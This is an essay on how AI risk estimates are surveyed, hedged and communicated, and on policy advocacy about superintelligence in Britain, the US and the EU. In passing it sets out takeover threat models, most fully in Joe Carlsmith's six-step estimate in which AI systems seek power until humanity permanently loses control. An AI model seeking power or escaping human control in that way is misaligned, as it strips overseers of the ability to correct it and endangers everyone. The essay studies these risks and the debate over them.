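| What the 2023 survey asked about | Median | Mean | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, as one of five | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
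| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction, so the correct answer to the third question can't be higher than the correct answer to the second. Respondents still gave a higher answer to the third, probably because a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Adding a 100-year deadline didn't change the median.

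Another experiment found a far larger effect. Ezra Karger and colleagues first told some college graduates the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them for the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". These graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower than graduates who were asked in the ordinary way. A critic could conclude that a researcher who writes "5%" means "very unlikely".

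AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably come across other rare dangers, give similar or slightly higher figures. The rounding argument seems right for people who have worked out a tiny number, but it is less convincing for people who have never worked out a number at all.

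### A short menu of answers

Most survey respondents seem to have chosen from a few round figures. Grace and colleagues report the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile answers. For the question about AI advances causing extinction, the gap was 19 points in 2022, when 149 people answered, and 19 points again in 2023, when 1,321 did. For the question about control, it was 29 points in both years. Percentile answers of 1% and 20% would produce the first gap exactly, and 1% and 30% would produce the second. If people had spread their answers smoothly, two samples of such different sizes would be unlikely to match so closely.

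Rounding affects how the results sound. The abstract of the 2023 paper reports how many people gave "at least" a 10% chance, but a later passage describes them as giving a "greater than 10%" chance. Field also uses "greater than" when he summarises the survey. That wording excludes anyone who said exactly 10%, which could be a large part of the group.

A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggested that some people can tell apart only about three kinds of probability, so that 10% may just mean "less than half". The *FAQ* gives some support to this. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence, as AI Impacts argues, that the result does not come from worried researchers being more willing to reply. But it also suggests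 that educated people say 5% when a disaster sounds unlikely and they can't rule it out, even if they aren't afraid of what others will think.

### Every group has its own middle

In 2022 Karger, Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts, many of them on particular dangers such as AI or pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. The participants argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but this barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

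The tournament counted an event as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived, so its 3% estimate excludes the permanent loss of control that AI Impacts included. Its participants also used much more of the scale. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Other groups have given much higher estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered almost the same question as the researchers in the 2023 survey, and their mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the sort of people who choose to attend such an event. In early 2021, 91% of the long-term AI researchers who answered a survey at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI gave at least a 10% chance that AI acting against its makers' intentions would drastically reduce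 the value of the future. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders of the field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

A "moderate" estimate of the risk of catastrophe is under 1% among superforecasters, about 5% among machine-learning researchers and perhaps 25% among people who work on the problem. Much of this difference comes from selection, because people who think the risk is high choose to work on it. But it also means that someone who wants to sound reasonable has to consider which group they are addressing.

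Individual estimates look just as scattered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 20% for Yoshua Bengio, 50% for Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, and more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The only figure on its list that doesn't look rounded is Paul Christiano's 46%. Christiano published that figure in 2023 as the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. A writer could make Christiano sound moderate or alarmed by choosing which number to quote.

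Researchers' views on what should be done may be changing faster than their risk estimates. In 2023, 35% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The questions were different and a lot had happened in between, but a researcher can come to support a slowdown without revising her estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe.

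### A forecast that nobody can score

People who take forecasting seriously care about calibration. If a calibrated forecaster says "10%" about a hundred different events, about ten of them happen. To encourage this, tournaments use scoring rules under which honesty pays. One common rule charges the forecaster the square of the distance between her forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p and states q, she expects to be charged

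p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. She does best by saying what she thinks.

The Brier score normally rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it fails to do so for extinction. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The first term applies only if extinction happens, when nobody is left to keep score. Only the second term remains, and it is smallest when q = 0. In every future where anyone keeps score, a forecaster who said 60% gets a penalty of 0.36 and one who said 1% gets 0.0001, whichever of them had the better reasons. A correct warning of extinction therefore never earns its author credit, while a false one is visible as soon as the forecast date has passed.

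Taken alone, this would push everybody toward zero. But forecasters also learn to avoid giving 0%, because another common rule, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty if the event then happens. Good forecasters therefore start from how often similar things have happened, adjust in small steps, and avoid both ends of the scale. This habit works very well for elections and wars. For extinction, it may make 5% look careful and 0% or 90% look amateurish, although no record of past extinctions has shown that the habit works there.

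The organisers of the persuasion tournament couldn't score its longest-range forecasts, so they also asked participants to predict what the other participants would say, which they could check at once. This is a clever way to make people study the opposing view, but it is a flawed incentive for honesty because it rewards people for knowing which views are respectable.

### How hedging would change the numbers

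A simple formula shows what a norm against extreme claims would do. Suppose a researcher believes the risk is p but feels uncomfortable standing far from m, the value that people she respects regard as sensible. She states the figure q that makes

(q − p)² + λ(q − m)²

as small as possible. The first part is her dislike of misstating her belief, and λ is how much she minds standing apart in comparison. The solution is

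q = (p + λm) / (1 + λ)

Suppose researchers shift their published estimates of catastrophe toward a moderate figure, m, and λ measures how strongly they do so. If λ is 0, a researcher publishes exactly what she believes. If λ is 1, she publishes the midpoint between her belief and m. With m at 10% and λ at 1, a researcher who believes 60% publishes 35% and one who believes 30% publishes 20%, but a sceptic who believes 1% publishes 5.5%. The gap between the most pessimistic researcher and the sceptic shrinks from 59 percentage points to 29.5 in their published estimates.

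The norm lowers high estimates and raises low ones. The sceptic's estimate changes more in proportion, growing more than fivefold while the pessimist's falls by less than half. Someone who averaged the public figures would overestimate how worried researchers are if most of them were sceptics, and underestimate it if most were pessimists.

The formula's predictions can also be tested against surveys. With m at 10% and λ at 1, nobody would state a risk below 5%, because even a person who believes 0% would be pulled up to 5%. Yet 42% of researchers gave an estimate below 5% in 2023, so no norm of that strength governs survey answers. It might still govern what researchers say on a podcast under their own names, where colleagues are listening.

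A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gives a rough estimate of λ. In 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discussed the risk for eight weeks. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. If each group was being pulled toward the other's starting point, λ was about 0.25 for the worried and less than 0.001 for the sceptics. The groups were tiny, and the worried group may have moved because they heard good arguments. Still, almost all of the movement was downward. Sceptics with a background in forecasting seem comfortable with very small numbers, so the formula probably overstates how much the norm raises their estimates.

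The respected value, m, can also move. Suppose a whole field privately puts the risk at 60%, starts with m at 10%, and then treats the average of what people say as the new m. The average statement is 35% in the first round, 47.5% in the second and almost 54% in the third. With this kind of hedging, public estimates still approach the private one, but with a delay. The delay is longer if everyone keeps quoting the same old survey, and people have been quoting AI Impacts' 5% for a decade.

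### Honest reasons to end up in the middle

A researcher can reach a moderate estimate without considering her reputation. Suppose she has an argument for a 90% risk but thinks there is a 50% chance that it contains a mistake, in which case she would put the risk at 5%. Her overall estimate should be the average of the two, 47.5%. The same reasoning raises a sceptic's estimate. If he has an argument for a 0.1% risk but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is wrong, in which case he would put the risk at 20%, his overall estimate should be about 4%.

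Deferring to colleagues can be honest too. If people as clever and well informed as she is say 10%, that is evidence, and she might sensibly give their view the same weight as her own, which produces the formula above with λ at 1. Others take what forecasters call the outside view and ask how often predictions of this kind have come true. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and most new technologies have turned out less dramatic than their inventors and critics expected. The commenter on *Four mindset disagreements* who defended this sort of caution thought it would lead to estimates far below 10%.

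A researcher who lowers her stated estimate from 60% to 35% may be sincerely deferring to others or saving face, and the number is the same either way. Her later behavior is more informative. If she believes the new figure, she will plan her life and advise officials on that basis, whereas if she is saving face, she will keep acting as though she believed 60%.

Critics charge that hedging is mostly a way to look sober. Jacob Coxon, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. Coxon had worked at two of the companies, so his account is some evidence that private and public statements differ, but he is one person and named nobody, so it can't show how large the difference is.

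The wording of some published estimates fits the charge that researchers moderate their claims. Hubinger said "more than 10%", which would be true whether he believed 11% or 70%. A lower limit like this lets a speaker sound close to the respected value without saying anything false. But an honest person who was sure of little beyond the lower limit would say the same thing.

Middling estimates also tend to shrink as other people repeat them. In the discussion under *Four mindset disagreements*, the post's author recalled that in 2018 Christiano had put the chance of AI improving very suddenly at about 30%. The author complained that people who had adopted Christiano's general outlook rarely treated sudden improvement as 30% likely, and rarely explained why they disagreed with that estimate.

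### Joe Carlsmith changes his mind

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, published the most explicit derivation of a middling estimate. He broke the danger from power-seeking AI into six steps, all occurring by 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts well enough to be dangerous | 65% |
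| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that is still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. This method usefully lets a critic say which step is wrong, but it also magnifies caution, because small reductions at each step compound. If Carlsmith had lowered each of the first five figures by a tenth of its value, as a careful person easily might, the figures he started with would have given 8.7%. There is no evidence that he did this.

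When he raised his estimate above 10% in a May 2022 note, he did not revise the six steps. Small changes would have been enough, since raising both of the 40% figures to 57% doubles the total. He explained his thinking more fully in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Seeing new AI models had made him more worried, although he had expected models like these to arrive. He thought this was a mistake in his earlier estimate, because a person who can foresee that she will become more worried should be more worried already. If she thinks she is equally likely to be at 20% or 5% in five years, her estimate today should be 12.5%.

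Carlsmith's reasons for his revision are good ones based on evidence, but a suspicious reader could explain it as a move toward his peers' views. Nearly all of the long-term AI researchers surveyed in 2021 gave double-digit figures to a similar question, so his original 5% was low for his circle. The formula also predicts that he would raise it. Either way, his revision fits poorly with the view that pressure among safety researchers always pushes estimates down.

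### Cautious forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against events, and cautious ones have done badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

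Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been unsure whether a recent speed-up would last or progress would return to its older, slower trend, and his forecasts often landed halfway between the two. This is the formula's compromise, reached without social pressure. It was reasonable but wrong, because progress followed one trend rather than the average of both.

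The researchers AI Impacts surveys also forecast progress in mathematics poorly. At the end of 2024, their median forecast was that AI would first solve a long-standing problem of the Millennium Prize kind around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as that summer, superforecasters gave this a 5% chance of happening in 2026.

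Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. He also reports that the best AI forecasting systems, which now match top humans on ordinary questions, have underestimated AI progress as well. These systems may have absorbed caution from the human writing they were trained on, but they don't risk embarrassment among colleagues, so their errors suggest that much of the underestimation comes from forecasting methods that rely heavily on the past.

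None of this settles the odds of extinction. Todd's results bear most directly on the first step in Carlsmith's table, and raising that step from 65% to 100% would raise the total from about 5% to about 8%. The disagreement between a 1% and a 60% forecaster lies mostly in the later steps, on how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could recover from a failure, and Todd didn't score forecasts on those questions. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now, even though they underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

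The persuasion tournament supports the same conclusion. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI won gold that year. But participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had little to do with how high they put the risk of extinction. Superforecasters, who had been further off, have since revised their forecasts. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected.

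### How listeners judge an uncertain expert

Hedging to look credible makes sense only if listeners trust people more when they hedge. Five experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020, one of them run on the BBC News website, suggest that this depends on how the uncertainty is expressed. Readers who saw a statistic with a numerical range trusted it only slightly less than readers who saw a single figure. Trust fell more when the text expressed the uncertainty in words, such as by saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. A researcher who says "between 10% and 50%" therefore loses only a little trust, less than one who says "it's very hard to know."

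Confidence impresses people, at least at first. In a 2004 study, Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people the forecasts of two financial advisers who were equally good at predicting which shares would rise. One gave moderate, well-calibrated probabilities and the other gave more extreme ones. Most people preferred the extreme adviser and thought he knew more. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that a confident witness lost more credibility than a cautious one when both turned out to have made an error. Most experts therefore have to weigh the appeal of sounding confident against the credibility they would lose if they were wrong. Someone who forecasts extinction with great confidence gets that appeal and, if the predicted date is far enough away, may never lose credibility for being wrong.

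In 2019, in the experiment closest to this subject, Lauren Howe and colleagues gave a representative sample of Americans different versions of a prediction about sea-level rise. Adding both a best case and a worst case to the central estimate increased people's trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The benefit of giving both disappeared when the scientists also admitted that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

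People who talk about AI tend to use the two versions that did not help. Campaigners give only the worst case, and careful academics add that nobody can put a number on it. Howe and colleagues' results suggest that Lena would do better to say that her estimate is 30% and that she could imagine it being as low as 5% or as high as 70%, and to stop there, even though this leaves out the fact that the range itself is a guess.

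## Do people who seek influence in government talk down the risk?

Officials decide whom to meet, appoint to advisory groups and consult on draft laws. People who want to change policy need this access, and officials tend to give it to those who seem practical. If a campaigner warns a minister about AI-assisted bioterrorism and asks for mandatory safety reports, he can act on her request, but if she tells him that humanity may not survive and that the largest companies should stop work, the problem is far beyond his powers. An adviser who notices this difference may start leading with bioterrorism, even if nobody asks her to.

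### What advisers trade for access

Eli Tyre had recently interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants. In a reply to Leahy and Alfour's *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), he guessed that many of them worried more about an AI takeover than about bioweapons, but talked about bioweapons because others would take them more seriously. He didn't call this lying, since they also believed in the bioweapons danger, but he thought it would be sad if almost everyone in a position to warn the government chose not to.

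Tyre also thought that advisers put pressure on one another. For example, young campaigners might go to Washington, propose a licensing scheme for AI and get basic facts about Congress wrong. The staff they met would be polite, then laugh about it over drinks. An established group proposing something similar six months later would have to overcome the bad impression. Advisers call this "poisoning the well", and nearly all of those Tyre spoke to worried about it when newcomers arrived. He suspected that this worry led everyone to say much the same things. One adviser disagreed and wanted a new group to choose its own message.

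Tyre admitted that he was not closely involved and that the advisers might be right about what would discredit them. His only example of someone who had lost standing by speaking openly about takeover was second-hand.

Tyre drew the line at direct questions. If an official asked an adviser about AI takeover and the adviser implied a lower risk than she believed, he would call that a lie. Oliver Habryka offered a possible case. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, who ran the think tank RAND, what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said "I don't know", then recommended outside audits and closer tracking of computing power. Habryka thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Evan Hubinger was somewhat disappointed by the answer but thought it a stretch to call it a lie. Habryka was inferring what Matheny privately believed, so the example shows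 an uninformative answer more clearly than a dishonest one.

### The case for saying it plainly

People repeatedly told Leahy and Alfour that stopping AGI would be best but was infeasible. These people said that asking for it would hurt their own credibility on feasible measures, so they would choose their words tactically without telling outright lies. Leahy and Alfour answered that this reasoning is partly self-fulfilling, because an opinion sounds extreme partly when respected people don't voice it. When they called for a halt, listeners replied that most safety experts disagreed, and pointed to the experts' support for responsible scaling policies.

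Leahy and Alfour wanted respected organisations to go first. The Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy would announce that a sane world would stop AGI development and that the risk of everyone dying otherwise exceeded 10%. Safety staff at the labs would then repeat the statement, followed by any lab heads who agreed. This is a sensible way to start the kind of cascade Kuran describes, because a statement from a major funder makes it easier for others to speak. But it works only if the organisations believe the statement, and Leahy and Alfour mostly assumed that they did.

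In 2024 MIRI shifted its main effort from technical research to policy and communication. It wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and wrote in its strategy, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it". Several people had advised MIRI to preserve its credibility by not sounding weird. MIRI replied that plenty of groups were already doing that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. It also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them.

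MIRI's best argument for speaking frankly was that it wanted a worldwide shutdown, which a legislator who has heard only about bioweapons has no reason to support. If he supports a safety bill, he will bargain it down as he would any other. MIRI accepted that officials might stop inviting it for a while. Speaking frankly lets listeners judge a forecast but doesn't make it right. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* welcomed the candour but complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky had no good record of predicting AI progress.

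Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case from experience in his 2025 essay on courage. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

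Soares claims that listeners copy a speaker's shame or confidence. If he is right, advisers may misread why a conversation failed. Suppose Lena, the invented researcher, mentions extinction to an official with an apologetic laugh, and he changes the subject. She may conclude that officials can't bear the topic, when he was only responding to her laugh. Soares supports the claim with anecdotes and no controlled test.

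He also reported that he and his colleagues had asked about seven national security professionals for comments on the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. MIRI published these refusals along with the praise, which makes the account more credible. The refusals also suggest that politicians were under the same pressure as their advisers.

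### Do many people really hold back?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted part of Soares's diagnosis in the discussion under the essay. Soares thought people who argue among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or 90% end up sounding unsure to officials, even though they are sure the race is reckless. Shlegeris knew nobody who spoke to officials without conviction for that reason. In his experience, the people who had worked on California's failed AI safety bill, SB 1047, would happily say it was ridiculous for companies to face so few constraints. He thought a bigger obstacle to conveying alarm was that so many safety researchers worked at AI companies.

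Soares replied that even this sentence was timid, because it mentioned "extreme risks" without saying whether they were small or large. He would have preferred the bill itself to mention the danger of extinction. The two men had watched similar people but disagreed about what counts as holding back, so a survey of advisers could settle the question only if it first defined the term.

Another commenter, who put the risk nearer 25%, had a sincere reason for not simply saying that the race should stop. He compared that slogan to Iranian leftists' demand that the Shah's regime should stop, which was right in a way but didn't address what would come next. He thought a movement to stop AI could also make many possible futures worse.

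Others admitted to holding back. The person who chose the essay for LessWrong's list of recommended posts wrote that warnings had made them more cautious than they now wished they had been. They still found Soares's argument only moderately convincing, because endorsements of a book are a selected sample. A commenter who had helped write a report, mostly in 2023, recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to the words "extinction" and even "AGI". He thought such caution was sometimes necessary then but no longer was by 2025. His account is more useful than most because it concerns particular words, though he didn't say who had objected to them.

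### Why an honest adviser might ask for less

An adviser may ask for a modest law because they think it would work. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Leahy and Alfour, gave rough figures that he said he had not considered carefully. He put the chance of doom at 35%. He thought a presidential order pausing the growth of models would lower it to 25%, a well-designed regulator to 5%, and an international halt of ten years or more, starting with computer chips, to 3%. On these figures, the regulator lowers the risk by 30 percentage points and the halt by 32. If he could campaign for only one of them, the halt would be the better choice only if he thought it at least 94% as likely to happen as the regulator.

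Someone with Soares's beliefs should choose differently. Suppose he thinks the risk is 95%, that a regulator would lower it to 94% and that a halt would lower it to 5%. He should then campaign for the halt, even if it is almost 90 times less likely to happen than the regulator. Much of the quarrel about courage therefore comes from a disagreement about which policies would work, and people on both sides can be equally honest. The arithmetic assumes that asking for a regulator doesn't affect the chance of a halt, which Leahy and Alfour deny.

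Paul Christiano, whose silence they had called the loudest, answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, and usually added that this would have serious drawbacks and would need clearer evidence. He had also published his 46% estimate that year, which supports his answer.

Hubinger wanted experts to be frank about the risk but did not think they had a duty to endorse a halt. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying publicly that the danger was real, but that pressure on them to recommend shrinking the economy had hurt it. He added that he would press a magic button to stop progress toward AGI for 50 years, which is consistent with wanting a halt but thinking that no available law would produce one.

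Advisers also build trust in steps. An official who has seen an adviser give sound advice on a small bill has a reason to listen when she later makes a stranger claim. In Morris's model, an early warning can make a later one less persuasive, which also favors starting small. But the adviser has to give the warning eventually, and if AI develops as quickly as she fears, she may not have many years to wait.

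The remaining question is whether leaving things out deceives the official. One commenter pointed out that people who meet him wrongly assume he doesn't take iron supplements, yet nobody would call him a liar. In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour reports a reader's argument that omission can't be lying, because a witness's oath asks for "the whole truth" separately from the truth. The oath seems to me to support Alfour at least as much as it supports the reader.

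A court asks witnesses for the whole truth because it depends on them for facts it can't discover itself. Officials depend on expert advisers in much the same way, so an adviser owes an official more candor than strangers owe each other. If an official asks an adviser what worries her most about AI, and the answer is takeover, she misleads him by leaving it out.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began in 2023 as a campaign against responsible scaling policies. Its director, Andrea Miotti, also worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture. ControlAI's later work in the British Parliament comes close to testing what Leahy and Alfour recommended.

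Between September 2024 and February 2026 the group gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them directly to members of the UK Parliament or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It asked them to support a statement that quotes Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads on "the risk of extinction from AI" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staff and MPs who saw an early version all predicted nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026, and 125 by May.

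García Martínez, who led the briefings, found the first ten supporters the hardest to win, because they saw more risk in taking a stance. Support then grew steadily to about 40 or 50. After that, members began introducing their colleagues, and support grew faster. Kuran's model predicts this pattern when people are waiting for others to go first.

The statement was milder than what Leahy and Alfour wanted from experts. It attributed the warning to other people and asked the government to keep a promise it had already made. ControlAI concentrated on prohibiting superintelligence only as lawmakers came to understand the issue. García Martínez also advises campaigners to compromise on details but not on essentials. Defenders of gradual persuasion can therefore claim part of the success, although ControlAI mentioned extinction from the start.

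*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, Effective Altruism Forum) compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and ranked its recruitment at or near the top. Its two writers disclosed that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The ranking depends on whether one counts all Westminster signatories or only MPs. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat in Westminster, about 70 a year, compared with 45 a year for the climate campaign Zero Hour. But only about half of the 93 were MPs, roughly 35 a year, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in its first year.

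None of the eight campaigns concerned AI, so the comparison can't show whether a quieter campaign would have done better. ControlAI reports that about half of the politicians it met who were not already supporters signed afterwards, but politicians who accept an invitation to hear about superintelligence are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore one. García Martínez also credits the spread of deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, which would have helped any campaign on AI.

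The evidence refutes the prediction that nobody would sign, but it doesn't show whether bluntness helped. To find out, ControlAI could randomly choose half of its next 100 lawmakers for a briefing that starts with bioweapons and makes the same request, then compare the two groups' signatures and what they did over the following year. With 50 lawmakers in each group, it would probably detect a difference in signing rates as large as 50% versus 25%, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

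Collecting signatures is also different from influencing ministers. Over roughly the same period, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Much of the gap reflects ControlAI's decision to approach ordinary members, who often have only a few staff and welcome help. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax thanked the group in the House of Lords for its help in preparing a speech on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI also drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced that September, and notes that such bills very rarely become law. So campaigners who speak bluntly do get drafting work, but from members with little power to pass bills.

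More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their number was not far below the 93 members at Westminster who had supported the much softer statement in May, but by September the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation had changed the debate. Fifteen of the signatories were former ministers. Like former lab employees, they could say things their successors could not, since serving ministers must support government policy in public.

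### What the quieter route has won

Advisers who worked through official channels have had more effect on actual rules. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report safety tests of their largest models to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He would have revoked a blunter order too, so the episode mainly shows that access to one administration can have little value under the next.

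California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a better test of small requests. Soares had urged its drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that this advice had been wrong and that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares, by contrast, thought that a bill that mainly required annual safety reports had encouraged politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance to treat AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He wrote that asking for reports was "practically fishy" if people really expected everyone to die.

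A few months after Soares's essay appeared, Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped SB 1047's most contested demands, including the ability to shut a model down. The drafter had correctly predicted that a weaker bill would pass more easily. Soares had not disputed that, but he thought weak bills did too little and led politicians to see the danger as small. That objection still applies to SB 53, which sets its threshold at 50 deaths.

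The European Union has gone further without a public campaign about extinction. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control among four risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess. Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting, although he had publicly warned of extinction for two years. Officials evidently don't exclude everyone who sounds alarmed, but few advisers have a credential like Bengio's Turing Award to offset that impression.

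### The words governments use

In 2023 Britain founded an AI Safety Institute and hosted an AI Safety Summit, whose declaration referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In February 2025, at a follow-up meeting in Paris, Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which the government said would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

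The new name affected researchers worried about discrimination more than those worried about AI takeover. The institute kept studying loss of control and later funded work on alignment. The language of security can also express serious alarm. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warning of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

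The American change probably mattered more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Researchers can demonstrate that a model helps someone attack a computer network, but MIRI argues in its communications strategy that nobody can demonstrate the capabilities it fears most until it is too late. An adviser who wants the center's attention therefore has a reason to talk about cyberattacks, whatever she thinks of the larger danger.

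The *International AI Safety Report* has to satisfy a different audience, because around 30 governments nominate experts to advise on it. Its chair, Bengio, has published his own estimate of the risk, but the report gives no probability for loss of control. The 2025 edition said only that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". That is accurate, and a chair shouldn't substitute his own estimate for the views of a hundred contributors. But it would be just as accurate whether one in ten experts were worried or nine in ten. The report could stay neutral and tell officials more by stating how many contributors hold each view.

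Official language about AI risk had become less guarded again by late 2026. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators had introduced bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the United States. In November, Davies (2026) quoted the Welsh MP leading the debate in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* on the duty to act "while we still can".

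Campaigners had by then persuaded Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, to discuss superintelligence in public, but he used the discussion to explain why he saw no need for a new law. At the Labour Party conference he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the necessary data centres and copyright law made it illegal to train such models. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law, since a company that trains on unlicensed work mainly risks a lawsuit from the owners.

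## Does blunt talk of catastrophe discredit the people who use it?

Many researchers soften their claims because they think strong ones backfire. Some expect that if they warn of disaster and none comes, nobody will listen to their next warning. Others worry more about their allies' words than their own, because if a few people talk about everyone dying, officials may lump careful researchers in with them.

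### Has anyone cried wolf?

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He argued that people were starting to discount their predictions because new systems kept coming out and the world hadn't ended. But unlike the boy in the fable, who says that a wolf is there, most people who worry about AI have said that a catastrophe may come, usually without giving a date.

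Dated predictions of AI catastrophe that have failed are hard to find. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043. Critics often cite OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay releasing its GPT-2 model, but the company was worried about misuse such as misinformation, not extinction. A writer sympathetic to the field once asked on Twitter for specific predictions of doom that had already failed, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, though, and many of them probably shared the writer's views.

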